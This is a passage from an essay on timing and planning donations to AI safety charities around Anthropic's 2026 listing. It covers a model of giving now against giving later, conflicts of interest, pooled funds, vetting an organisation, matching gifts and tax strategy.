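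This disagreement affects the value of a political gift more than that of most research grants, because a bad law can do harm, while a failed research project usually just wastes the money. Suppose a donor thinks a candidate's preferred law has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. The law's expected value is 0.2 units, a fifth of what it would be if the donor were certain it was good. A political gift that seemed five times as valuable as other gifts under that certainty would be only as valuable as they are.

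## Giving before the money from AI companies arrives, 2025 and 2026

Early money can help a candidate win endorsements, and a similar argument applies to charities that expect much larger donations soon. Jeff Kaufman, who had argued mildly against lotteries, normally gives half his income. In December 2025 he was considering giving from his savings as well, because he expected many of Anthropic's employees to become rich and to support causes he cares about.

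Kaufman (2025) noted in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* that many Anthropic staff, including early employees, are effective altruists or have an outlook shaped by the movement. If Anthropic went public, they could sell their shares, and at the $300 billion valuation then under discussion their gifts might come to billions of dollars. Charities cannot absorb such sums quickly, and Kaufman had found while running a detection programme at SecureBio that expansion takes time. He expected that the groups he most wanted to support would soon be limited more by capacity than by money. Donations made before then would therefore do more good, especially if they helped the groups prepare to use the larger sums.

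In Kaufman's example, other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 can give all of it now, or half now and half in a year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's total by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but next year's by only 1%. If equal percentage increases do equal good, that $100,000 does nearly nine times as much good if given now. Kaufman told a commenter that his main point was that a project can usually do more with funding that rises steadily than with funding that jumps.

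He also had in mind his past mistake of not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it. But he acknowledged that Anthropic might fail, that it might take years to go public, and that its staff might want to fund different things from him.

### A listing seven months early

Kaufman relied on the prediction market Manifold for the date; its median forecast was June 2027. Around that time, Forbes Ukraine's *Розробник Claude готується до IPO раніше за OpenAI*, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had hired a law firm to prepare for a listing. One source thought the listing could happen in 2026, but another thought that was unlikely. A commenter on Kaufman's post guessed there was a 50% chance that Anthropic would never list.

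In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration to the US securities regulator. It priced its shares at $83 in November, and trading began on the 19th.

| | Figures from around December 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of listing | June 2027 | 19 November 2026 |
| Valuation | $300 billion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Value of the founders' pledges | About $30 billion | $112 billion |

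Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That pledge would be worth $30 billion at Kaufman's valuation, if each founder held about 1.8% of the company, as Forbes later estimated. At the offer price, it would be worth $112 billion.

The higher valuation weakens one objection to Kaufman's example. A commenter pointed out that funding linked to effective altruism, across all causes, was about $900 million a year. A tenfold increase would require $9 billion a year, which seemed a lot because it was 3% of a $300 billion company. The same amount is 0.6% of a $1.5 trillion company.

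### When staff can sell or give their shares

Most of this wealth was still locked up in December 2026. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after Anthropic publishes its first quarterly results in early 2027, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must commit in advance to the number of shares, price and date of each sale, and many will have to wait 60 days after making such a plan before they can sell. The restrictions also cover gifts, and KSL reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

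The founders have to wait longer, according to the prospectus schedule described in Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry*. They can transfer up to 29% of their holdings from about mid-May 2027, or earlier if Anthropic publishes its first-quarter results before then. The rest will be transferable by about mid-November. At the offer price, the 29% would be worth roughly $40 billion.

Some staff had money to give well before the listing. In May 2025 Anthropic offered to buy up to 20% of the shares of people who had worked there for at least two years, with a limit of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026, current and former employees could sell up to $6 billion of shares in a second sale. The money therefore arrived in stages, and a donor who gave in 2025 was already later than some of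 the staff.

A gift in December 2026 still comes before most of the new money. After the restrictions ease, an employee has to sell or transfer shares and choose a recipient, and the recipient has to hire people. Many charities will probably not see the full effect on their budgets until late 2027 or 2028.

### What a year's delay costs

Whether to give now or in a year depends on how much funding will grow, how quickly returns diminish and what savings earn in the meantime. Suppose total funding grows by a factor of *g* over the year and savings earn a return of *r*. Suppose also that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ (total funding)^*e*, the same rule as in the earlier check of Todd's estimate. Then

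value of a dollar given now ÷ value of a dollar saved for a year = *g*^*e* ÷ (1 + *r*)

At *e* = 1, the value of an extra dollar halves when total funding doubles. If funding doubles in a year and savings earn 7%, a dollar given now is worth about 1.9 times as much as a dollar saved and given a year later (2 ÷ 1.07).

| Growth in funding over the year | *e* = 1 | *e* = 0.5 | *e* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
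| None | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Doubles | 1.87 | 1.32 | 1.15 |
| Triples | 2.80 | 1.62 | 1.30 |
| Grows tenfold | 9.35 | 2.96 | 1.86 |

If funding does not grow, waiting is better because the donor will have 7% more to give. If returns diminish slowly, an early dollar is only 15% to 32% more valuable even if funding doubles.

Funding in the year after Kaufman's post provides a rough check on his argument. Based on figures in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, AI safety funding grew by a factor of 3.3 between 2025 and 2026. By the formula, a dollar given in 2025 was worth about 3.1 times as much as one saved until 2026 if *e* is 1, and about 1.7 times if *e* is 0.5. Kaufman was right that more money was coming, at least for AI safety. But nearly all the growth came through Coefficient Giving, Longview, the OpenAI Foundation and Macroscopic Ventures, before most Anthropic staff could sell their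 shares.

The formula overstates the advantage of giving early if the number of good projects grows with funding. If funding doubles while the number of good projects grows by half, each project has only a third more money available. At *e* = 1, this reduces the advantage of giving early from 1.87 to 1.25. If the number of good projects also doubles, the advantage disappears.

An early gift can help an organisation expand. Suppose $100,000 pays for a research manager this year, which lets the group use an extra $500,000 from a large funder next year. If the funder's next-best grant would have done 80% as much good, moving the $500,000 to this group adds $100,000 worth of good, on top of whatever the manager achieves directly. A donor who pays a tenth of the salary can claim roughly a tenth of that gain. Kaufman favoured this kind of early gift most, and it only works if the large funder later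 provides the money.

Giving now can be better even if donors are unsure that funding will grow. Suppose funding will either double or stay the same, and *e* is 1. A saved dollar will be worth 1.07 × (1 − *q*/2), where *q* is the chance of doubling, so giving now is better if *q* is above about 13%. At *e* = 0.5, *q* has to be above about 22%, which even a sceptic could have believed in December 2025.

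The multiple applies only to money whose timing changes. Suppose a donor with $20,000 had planned to give half now and half next year. If funding doubles and *e* is 1, that plan does as much good as giving $15,350 now. Giving the whole $20,000 now does 30% more good than the original plan, not 87% more, because only half the money is given earlier. The donor would then have nothing to give next year unless they earned or saved more.

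### Can an early gift do ten times as much good?

One argument on the EA Forum goes much further than Kaufman's. According to it, some donors have opportunities now that could do at least ten times as much good per dollar as donations that institutions or AI company staff can make next year. These donors are US citizens who have money available today, don't work at an AI company and would gain little from a tax deduction.

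Timing alone cannot account for a factor of ten. By the formula, AI safety funding would have to grow 10.7-fold in a year at *e* = 1, from $1.8 billion to about $19 billion, and more than a hundredfold at *e* = 0.5.

A donor can get closer by giving early and choosing gifts that larger funders cannot make. Coefficient Giving estimated that its recommendations to outside donors were two to five times as valuable as Good Ventures' marginal grants. If funding doubles, multiplying that range by the advantage of giving a year early gives 2.6 to 6.6 at *e* = 0.5 and 3.7 to 9.3 at *e* = 1. In an unpublished estimate, Stein-Perlman put the best political gifts, which the law caps for all donors, at five times the value of gifts to lobbying groups. Using that multiplier gives about the same upper figure, although the baseline is different.

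Multiplying these estimates may also count the same advantage twice. An opportunity can look five times as good to Coefficient Giving partly because it is urgent, and the timing model already measures urgency. According to the forum argument, certain AI safety groups would exchange several dollars in two years for one dollar today. If a group would give up three dollars, the implied factor is about 1.7 a year, close to the 1.9 in the model. That supports a moderate advantage to giving early, although the groups benefit if donors hurry.

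A factor of ten is therefore possible for an exceptional gift that few others can make, but only with values at the top of every range. For an ordinary gift to a research charity, a factor between 1 and 2 is more reasonable.

### How quickly the staff will give, and to what

According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, people who made fortunes in technology have rarely turned to philanthropy until long after their companies went public, though Moskovitz and Mark Zuckerberg began giving around the time of Facebook's listing. A commenter on Kaufman's post thought very few people under 40 had given away even millions after a windfall. Another said they would spread such gifts over many years, because US law limits how much a donor can deduct each year.

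Anthropic gives its staff unusually strong incentives to donate. It matches gifts of shares three to one for longer-serving employees and one to one for newer ones, and about half of its employees take part in donation matching, as Olson reports. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* relays TechCrunch's estimates that employees may have pledged about $23 billion and that the company may add about $53 billion. These totals depend on the share price and on whether employees honor their pledges. Some of the shares may go into donor-advised funds, where they can stay for years before any charity receives them.

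It is harder to tell how many staff share Kaufman's priorities. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* reports, citing the Financial Times, that more than 60 current and former employees have taken Giving What We Can's 10% pledge. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, so those 60 would be only about 1% of the staff even if they all still worked there. But early employees own far more of the company than recent ones, and a few of them could give more than everyone else combined.

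Much of the money will go to other causes. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, and Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, have been preparing for new donors, according to KSL. At least one founder plans to give to a US government savings scheme for children. But AI safety is a small enough field that a minor share could change it greatly. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that the leading US AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended philanthropy. Five per cent of that would be about $1.85 billion, enough to double the field's 2026 total.

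*Voluntary, revocable* (Canelakes, 2026) stresses that the founders can withdraw their pledges and that the pledges' value depends on the share price. Anthropic's stock traded between $73.85 and $115.10 in its first two weeks, according to *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026). The founders' $112 billion would have been worth about $100 billion at the low and $155 billion at the high, a difference of thirty times the whole field's funding in 2026.

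A fall in the share price would not threaten past donations as the collapse of FTX did. Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would claw back donations from legitimately earned shares, even if the AI industry collapsed. Charities would still suffer if they had hired staff in expectation of gifts that never came. Small donors who give now to help a group expand could ask what it would do if the larger gifts arrived two years late.

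Funding may not jump as sharply as in Kaufman's example. A commenter argued that Coefficient Giving and GiveWell can anticipate the new donors too, so they should already be spending more, until an extra dollar does about as much good in one year as in the next. Coefficient Giving has partly done so. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July 2026 that it might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster in response to these trends. But its shortage of grantmakers limits how much it can even out the field's funding over time, particularly for small groups.

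### Work that the new money may pass over

Anthropic's employees have reasons to prefer some kinds of AI safety work to others. According to Transformer, it is reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, Evitable and MIRI will receive little from them, because these groups criticise the industry or want to slow it down. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has argued for measures that help companies reduce risk without slowing them down. An employee may sincerely agree with him and also own shares that would lose value if AI development stopped. Some donors also expect most of the money to stay in the United States.

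The timing model implies that a donor need not hurry to support groups that Anthropic's staff will avoid. If PauseAI US will receive none of the new money, its funding will not double, and a gift next year will be worth about as much as a gift now plus a year's interest. The group may be an excellent choice because it is neglected, but it will still be neglected in 2028. The case for giving early is strongest for groups that the new donors will want to support and that cannot yet use much more money, such as a training programme with too few mentors or a research group with no operations staff.

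This reasoning assumes that the group can wait. If it is about to lose its staff, or hopes to influence a law that comes to a vote this spring, a gift next year is a poor substitute for one now.

Two very large corporate funds are unlikely to change these choices much in 2027. Anthropic has committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, to a Public Benefit Fund. Because the fund excludes political giving, it will not replace small political gifts. Olson reports that Anthropic plans to keep its AI safety research inside the company and use the fund for other giving, possibly including work on the effects of AI on jobs. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, the company has not said who will be eligible or when the fund will pay out.

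The OpenAI Foundation matters sooner, because the bulletin projects that it will supply about a seventh of AI safety funding in 2026. Its early public grants had a different purpose. In *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, Taylor (2025) announced a $50 million programme for AI literacy, community innovation and economic opportunity. A foundation this size will probably favour large grants to established organisations. If so, small donors have less reason to support those organisations, but about as much reason as before to fund a researcher who needs $15,000.

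### Saving to give later

Some reasons to wait apply to giving in any cause. Savings earn a return, donors learn more about which groups do good work, and they can keep money for emergencies. Someone with $20,000 in reserve in July 2023 could have paid for a project that the Long-Term Future Fund had approved but could not afford. In mid-2025 the same reserve could have helped keep Apart Research open.

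A reserve is most valuable when other funders have lost money. Suppose there is a 60% chance that funding doubles next year, a 20% chance that it stays the same and a 20% chance that a crash in AI shares halves it. At *e* = 1, an extra dollar would be worth half as much as today if funding doubled and twice as much if it halved. A saved dollar would on average be worth 1.07 × (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2), or 0.96 of a dollar given now. The 20% chance of a crash therefore removes nearly all the advantage of giving early, as long as the donor's own savings hold their value in a crash, which savings in technology shares might not.

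Saving to give later also has risks, because people change their minds, lose their jobs or start families, and spend the money on something else. A donor-advised fund prevents this by committing the money to charity, but that money can't later go to political donations.

AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI will become powerful enough to transform society, also affect the choice. If AI reaches that point before a donor gives, the money may come too late to reduce the risk. Let *h* be the chance that AI reaches that point in the coming year. A saved dollar is then worth (1 − *h*) times as much on average, so the advantage of giving now is the earlier figure divided by (1 − *h*). The table assumes that *h* is the same every year and that *e* is 1.

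| Donor thinks there is a 50% chance within | Yearly chance | Giving now, if funding does not grow | Giving now, if funding doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6.7% | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 1.07 | 2.15 |
| 3 years | 20.6% | 1.18 | 2.35 |

With a ten-year forecast, the risk of being too late almost exactly cancels the 7% return. Shorter forecasts favour giving now. Over a single year they matter less than whether funding doubles, but they matter much more to someone who plans to save for a decade. At 7% a year, $10,000 grows to about $19,700 in ten years. If there is a 50% chance that within three years it will be too late for the money to help, the chance that it can still help after ten years is about 10%, so the savings are worth about $1,950 on average.

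Short timelines can also be a reason to hold some money back. The most useful research may become possible only when AI systems are similar to the dangerous ones, and a group may need money within weeks then. AI tools may also make research cheaper. If they let a safety group do twice as much with each dollar next year, that alone would offset a doubling of funding. A donor who expects this could give most of the budget now and keep a small reserve. But large funders will have reserves too, and an individual's $5,000 will matter then only if it can reach someone faster than their money can.

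If Anthropic adds three dollars in shares for every dollar in shares an employee gives, the charity receives four dollars' worth. For that employee, waiting a year to give matched shares is better than giving unmatched cash now, unless a dollar now is worth more than about four times as much to the charity as a dollar in a year. Kaufman's advice is meant for donors without such a match.

### Donors with no tie to an AI company

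Some nonprofits check what AI companies claim about the safety of their models. METR measures what advanced models can do and investigates their behaviour, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute works on independent audits. If such a group depends on money from the company it assesses, readers cannot easily tell whether a favourable report reflects the evidence or the group's interest in future funding.

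Anthropic's February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it intends to manage the risks of its models, provides for independent reviews of its safety claims and requires the reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. But Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, noted that many Anthropic employees are part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. Such donations don't give a reviewer shares in Anthropic, but they can make it reluctant to publish something that would anger its donors or reduce the value of what they have left to give.

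An evaluator that refuses company money still has to decide whether to accept gifts from current employees, from former employees who still own shares, and from pooled funds that either group has contributed to. Gifts from pooled funds are the hardest to police, because an evaluator could refuse a cheque from an employee and receive the same person's money through a fund. Coefficient Giving and Longview both advise outside donors, and Transformer expects both to benefit from Anthropic employees' giving.

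Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, also has ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor in the company. KSL reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of favouring Anthropic, but these ties don't show that it has. They do mean that an evaluator looking for money with no connection to Anthropic has fewer options than the number of funders suggests.

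Ordinary donors can help here because most of them have no financial ties to AI companies. If an evaluator spends $5 million a year and wants a fifth of it from unconnected individuals, it needs 100 gifts of $10,000. One rich donor with no AI holdings could supply the same $1 million, so having no ties matters much more than the size of the gift. A single $10,000 gift changes little unless others also give. Before giving for this reason, a donor can ask the group for its written policy on gifts from AI companies and their staff, and ask what share of last year's income came from people or funds with a stake in a company it evaluates.

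## Planning a year's giving on different budgets, December 2026

Few effective altruists give the $15,000 a year needed to join even the donor network with the lowest threshold. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* found a median donation in 2018 of about $684. Half the respondents gave less than 3.2% of their income, a fifth gave 10% or more, and 1.3% of donors supplied 57% of the money. When the survey last asked about amounts, in 2020, the median was $2,000 even among people who were "earning to give", which means choosing a job partly for what it lets them donate.

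Global poverty charities received the largest share of the 2018 donations, 39% among respondents who named their recipients. Recent figures cover organisations that direct donations rather than individual donors. Moore (2026) estimates in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* that about half of the money such organisations moved in 2025 went to global health and about 30% to global catastrophic risks, which include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. But Coefficient Giving and GiveWell account for roughly 80% of that money. Without them, catastrophic risks received about 20%, down from 30% in 2024, and climate change received about the same share. Moore calls these estimates rough, and they include wealthy donors, so they are only a loose guide to how people with modest budgets give.

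Donors' opinions are spread more evenly across causes than the money is. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* (2025) found that at least half of respondents to the 2024 survey wanted each major cause to receive significant resources.

A donor who chooses AI safety will find little professional advice. Moore counts nine organisations with three or more full-time staff working on evaluation or grantmaking, and Founders Pledge is the only charity evaluator on his list that covers AI risk. Many small donors therefore read what other donors publish about their choices.

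### Two donors who publish their reasons

Zvi Mowshowitz, the blogger who founded Balsa Research, has recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three rounds. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) sorts organisations by field and gives each one two ratings. The first is his confidence that the group is a good choice, and even a "low" rating is meant as praise. The second is how much money the group could use: under about $250,000, between that and $2 million, or more than $2 million. A $10,000 gift covers at least 4% of the need in the lowest band and at most 0.5% in the highest.

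Mowshowitz tells readers to use their own view of what would help. He thinks the best gifts come from local knowledge, because large funders have probably already paid for the good projects that everyone can see. The visible projects that remain are often those that others examined and declined. A donor avoids this problem by knowing why a good project has no money, perhaps because nobody else has heard of it.

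His first choice is Lightcone Infrastructure. He discloses long friendships with its staff and a seat on the board of its former parent organisation. He does not list groups he considers poor choices for extra money, so a reader cannot tell whether he rejected a missing group or never looked at it.

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, Michael Dickens (2025) starts from the goal of a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone proves it safe. He thinks there are no good plans for avoiding extinction and that campaigning for a pause is the least bad. He looked for grantmakers to defer to, found none he trusted enough, and reviewed the organisations himself. He planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, which organises protests and letter-writing campaigns and, he says, gets no support from grantmakers.

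In 2024 he gave to protest groups based on what he calls vague arguments. The next year he reviewed the research on whether protests work. The better studies made him fairly confident that peaceful protests help, but they covered nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones like PauseAI's.

Dickens and Mowshowitz disagree about what a donor should reward. Part of Dickens's case for PauseAI US is that it does things nobody else does and might not be able to continue without his support. Mowshowitz warns against always giving where the need is most desperate, because organisations then gain by putting their best work at risk, and those that keep their costs low lose out. He would also reward people for past successes. Dickens's approach seems better for a single $5,000 gift, which is too small to change how any charity behaves. Mowshowitz's warning matters more when many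 donors follow the same rule year after year.

Mowshowitz and Dickens both distrust large institutions, but their advice is not fully independent. Mowshowitz formed many of his views while working for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Dickens trusts that fund more than any other grantmaker. Posts like theirs can also direct more money than the writers give themselves. One reader told Dickens that his posts had inspired a large part of almost $30,000 in donations, 70% of it to AI policy groups.

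### Which pooled funds still take small gifts

Two funds that small donors relied on have closed. One of them, Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, was open to the general public and stopped accepting new gifts in 2026. It had granted more than $3.5 million since August 2022, and Longview planned a last round of grants for late 2026. The fund favoured groups whose case a wide range of donors could understand, and often those that benefited from having many supporters.

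The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million between 2017 and 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds* (2026), one of its managers gives two reasons for closing it. The team had other valuable work to do, and the fund's most unusual grants created legal risk for the charity that housed it. About $2.8 million of the remaining money will go to existing applicants and similar projects. Much of that will pass through Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method of dividing money. The platform normally charges 5% but waived the fee for this transfer. A commenter replied that the larger conflict of interest remains, since many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them.

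The other $0.9 million (about) went to the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team. EA Funds expects most of the fund's grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal. It asks donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports, the first of which is due by the end of December. Giving What We Can relied on an evaluation of the old fund but does not think the result carries over to the new one. In *Transformative AI Fund*, Giving What We Can counts it as a good sign that the old managers handed over money they could have given out as grants. It expects to evaluate the new fund in early 2027.

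Some of the old managers continue part-time at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which split off from the Long-Term Future Fund in December 2023. It passes on all of each gift except payment fees. The fund's undated page *Reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI* says the team is still preparing announcements of the fund's own grants, and instead lists grants the team made for the old fund. Donors could ask for the newer list. The fund's page on the donation site Every.org, *AI Risk Mitigation Fund*, names Lightcone as its host but a different charity, Effective Ventures Foundation USA, as the legal recipient. Donors may want to ask which is right before sending a large gift.

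Giving What We Can also runs the Risks and Resilience Fund, which used to divide its money between the two funds that closed. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. Some of the money received from October 2026 may go to that fund, and Giving What We Can will hold the rest until evaluations in early 2027.

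Money in Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund has been delayed before. In December 2025 the fund sent the Long-Term Future Fund $376,775, the same amount it had sent the Emerging Challenges Fund in July, October and December combined. The Emerging Challenges Fund had received about $325,000 of its share in July, five months before the Long-Term Future Fund received anything comparable. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* page attributes the delay to EA Funds' merger with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

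Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, accepts gifts to its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund. It put more than $1 million into projects on advanced AI in the first half of 2026, according to its *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). But the three October grants listed in Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* total $250,000. Only the largest, $100,000 for talks on AI and nuclear weapons, concerns AI. The other two deal with conflict and surveillance in space.

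| Fund | New gifts in December 2026 | Main point to check |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Closed | Final grant report |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Closed | Final grants |
| Transformative AI Fund | Open | First quarterly report |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Open | List of its own grants |
| Risks and Resilience Fund | Open | How long the money will wait, and how much goes to AI |
| Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund | Open | Share spent on AI |

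A cautious donor might wait for Giving What We Can's evaluation of the Transformative AI Fund. In the timing model above, if AI safety funding doubles over the year and *e* is 1, waiting four months reduces a gift's value by about 21%. If there is a 25% chance that the evaluation leads the donor to an option twice as good, waiting is worth 0.79 × (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 2), or about 0.99 times as much as giving now. A donor who thinks the evaluation is unlikely to change their choice has little reason to wait.

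### Vetting one organisation in an afternoon

A donor who wants to choose a recipient directly can learn a good deal in about four hours by answering five questions:

- What would extra money pay for?
- How many months could the group keep going on the money it has?
- Which other funders has it asked, and what did they decide?
- What has it achieved that would not have happened anyway?
- Who thinks it is a bad use of money, and why?

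AI Safety Camp, a remote programme where newcomers work on research projects with experienced leaders, published an appeal in early 2026 that shows how much donors can learn from public documents.

The first $126,000 would pay for the camp's twelfth edition, covering organisers' salaries and project support, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and computing. The next $54,000 would let the camp plan further ahead and look for another organiser. Someone considering giving $5,000 should therefore ask how much the camp has already raised. They might also ask how $54,000 can pay for both a reserve and another organiser, since it would probably not cover a full-time salary for long.

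The forum version of the appeal gives no figure for reserves, but one email asking for it should settle the question. Both a direct answer, such as "We have money until June", and a refusal to say would be useful.

The appeal mentions one important supporter, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which was matching donations. That suggests an experienced funder had looked at the camp and wanted it to have more money. The appeal doesn't say which funders had declined. Groups rarely volunteer this, but many will explain if a donor asks. The reasons matter more than the number of refusals, because a funder may have declined only because it doesn't support training programmes, which says nothing about the quality of this one.

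The camp says participants in its eleven editions have produced research, found jobs and started organisations, and it links to lists of these results. A donor can pick five participants from an edition two or three years ago and look up what they do now, which takes about an hour. To learn what difference the camp made, the donor could ask whether it has followed up applicants who narrowly missed a place.

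The appeal also quotes Mowshowitz, who calls the camp "the gold standard for this type of thing". This is only mild evidence in the camp's favour, mainly that people he trusts like it. He begins with "by all accounts", so he is passing on other people's opinions, and he says only that he would start with the camp if he were going to back a training programme. In his 2025 post he explains that he gave such programmes low priority.

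Nobody had commented on the forum post, so a donor has to look elsewhere for criticism. The camp wants to help start projects to slow down AI development, and a donor who thinks a slowdown would do harm might reasonably decide not to give. Others could ask how much of their gift would support those projects.

Public criticism is easier to find for PauseAI US. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (Dickens, 2024) accused the group of deception and argued that donations to it did more harm than good. Dickens gave to it anyway and planned to give more the following year. New donors should read the accusation and the replies before relying on his conclusion, because funding a charity that damages its own cause is worse than wasting the money.

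### When a match adds money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations to AI Safety Camp through Manifund dollar for dollar until 31 March 2026. When the appeal went out, $50,000 of the match was left. The fund's wealthy backers make such pledges during its grant rounds. According to Granted AI, a listing of grant opportunities, they set a rate and a maximum for each recipient.

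A one-to-one match seems to double a gift, but how much it adds depends on where the other dollar would have gone. Let *r* be the match rate and *c* the chance that the matching money would not otherwise have reached the group. Let *b* be the good that money would have done elsewhere, as a share of the good it does at the group. If the group can use all the money equally well, each dollar given is worth

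1 + *r* × *c* × (1 − *b*)

| What would have happened to the matching money | *c* | *b* | Value of a $1,000 gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The funder would have paid the group anyway | 0 | any | $1,000 |
| 50% chance that other donors would have used up the match | 0.5 | 0.8 | $1,100 |
| It would have gone to grants 80% as good | 1 | 0.8 | $1,200 |
| It would have done no good at all | 1 | 0 | $2,000 |

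The second row is easy to overlook. If other people were going to give the camp $50,000 before the deadline, an additional $1,000 would only draw matching money that the camp would have received anyway. A match is therefore most valuable when some of it is likely to go unused, which a donor can check by asking the group near the deadline how much is left.

The value of *b* depends on what the donor thinks of the funder's other grants. A donor who believes they do only 30% as much good as the camp should value each $1,000 given under a fully conditional match at $1,700. The match should hardly matter to a donor who thinks the other grants do about as much good as the camp.

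Some evidence suggested that the matching offer to AI Safety Camp was conditional. Donors had to send the camp a receipt and let the Survival and Flourishing Fund contact them to confirm that they qualified. A funder that intended to pay the full $50,000 regardless would have little reason to check. The requirement doesn't show what the fund would have done with unclaimed money. That is the most useful thing to ask about a match, because the match adds nothing if the charity will receive the money anyway.

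A match can bring in money even if it doesn't influence the donor. *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) records a $100,000 gift to Lightcone that the Survival and Flourishing Fund later matched, at least in part, though the donor had not known about the offer. The fund was also matching up to $1.3 million in gifts to MIRI and up to $900,000 in gifts to Palisade Research, which demonstrates the offensive capabilities of AI systems to policymakers. When several matches are open at once, a match is useful only for choosing between groups that already look about equally good.

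### Combining several years' gifts

Many Americans get little tax relief from giving the same amount every year, because the standard deduction is larger than their gifts. They can get more relief by putting several years' gifts into one tax year. A donor-advised fund lets them do this without choosing the recipients right away.

The figures below are for a single person with an income of $150,000 and a 24% tax rate, under the 2026 rules described in the section on political donations. They compare giving $10,000 a year for three years with giving $30,000 in the first year and nothing in the next two.

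| Donor's other deductions | Tax saved by giving yearly | Tax saved by giving at once | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $720 | $3,156 | $2,436 |
| $8,000 a year | $828 | $5,076 | $4,248 |
| Enough to itemise every year | $6,660 | $7,020 | $360 |

In the first row, $29,250 of the $30,000 is deductible, which is $13,150 more than the standard deduction, and 24% of that is $3,156. Combining two years' gifts instead would gain this donor only $276. At this income and level of giving, the gain is largest when other deductions come to about $8,000, roughly half the standard deduction. Above that, the gain shrinks because yearly gifts also save more tax. The donor must also have $30,000 available at the start.

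If the donor gives the $30,000 straight to charities, they also benefit from giving early, where the timing model favours it. If they put it in a donor-advised fund and release $10,000 a year, they get the tax saving and more time to learn before choosing charities, but the charities get the money no sooner than they would from yearly gifts. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What to Know in 2026* (2026) passes on advice that charities should keep in touch with such donors, because donors get the tax benefit before any charity gets the money. A donor can guard against delay by setting a date for each grant when they open the account.

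Dickens keeps most of his charitable money in a donor-advised fund, which cannot support political groups, so he had to list the political options separately and find other money for them. Donors who may want to support a campaign in 2028 will need to keep that money in an ordinary account.

### Tax relief outside the United States

In the United Kingdom, Gift Aid adds 25% to a taxpayer's gift to a registered charity, so the charity receives £10,000 from a gift of £8,000. A donor who pays income tax at 40% can then claim back £2,000, which reduces their cost to £6,000. British donors do not have to exceed a threshold like the American standard deduction to get this relief, so they gain much less from combining several years' gifts into one.

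In many other countries, donors get tax relief only if they give through a local charity. Moore lists national organisations that each moved more than $1 million in donations in 2025, including Doneer Effectief in the Netherlands, Gi Effektivt in Norway, Ge Effektivt in Sweden, Ayuda Efectiva in Spain and RC Forward in Canada. Effektiv Spenden does similar work in Germany and has run its own pooled fund for long-term risks. Two of the usual destinations for AI money have closed, so donors should ask where any such fund now sends it.

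The groups that qualify for tax relief in a donor's country may not include the one the donor prefers. By the equal-cost reasoning used for political gifts, if a donor gets 40% relief at home, giving abroad without relief makes sense only if each dollar there does at least 1.67 times as much good (1 ÷ 0.6).

### Three worked budgets

The plans below are illustrations, not advice. Each assumes a US donor whose top priority is existential risk from AI, who values their time at $50 an hour and who has no ties to an AI company.

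| Yearly budget | Hours | Cost of time, as a share of the gift | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 2 | 10% | A pooled fund |
| $10,000 | 14 | 7% | One small organisation |
| $50,000 | 60 | 6% | $30,000 to an established small group, $10,000 to a new project, $10,000 in reserve |

A donor with $1,000 gives to the Transformative AI Fund. They spend an hour reading its first quarterly report and another comparing the fund with the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Forty hours of research would take time worth twice as much as the gift, and Mowshowitz likewise tells small donors to check only as much as is worth their time.

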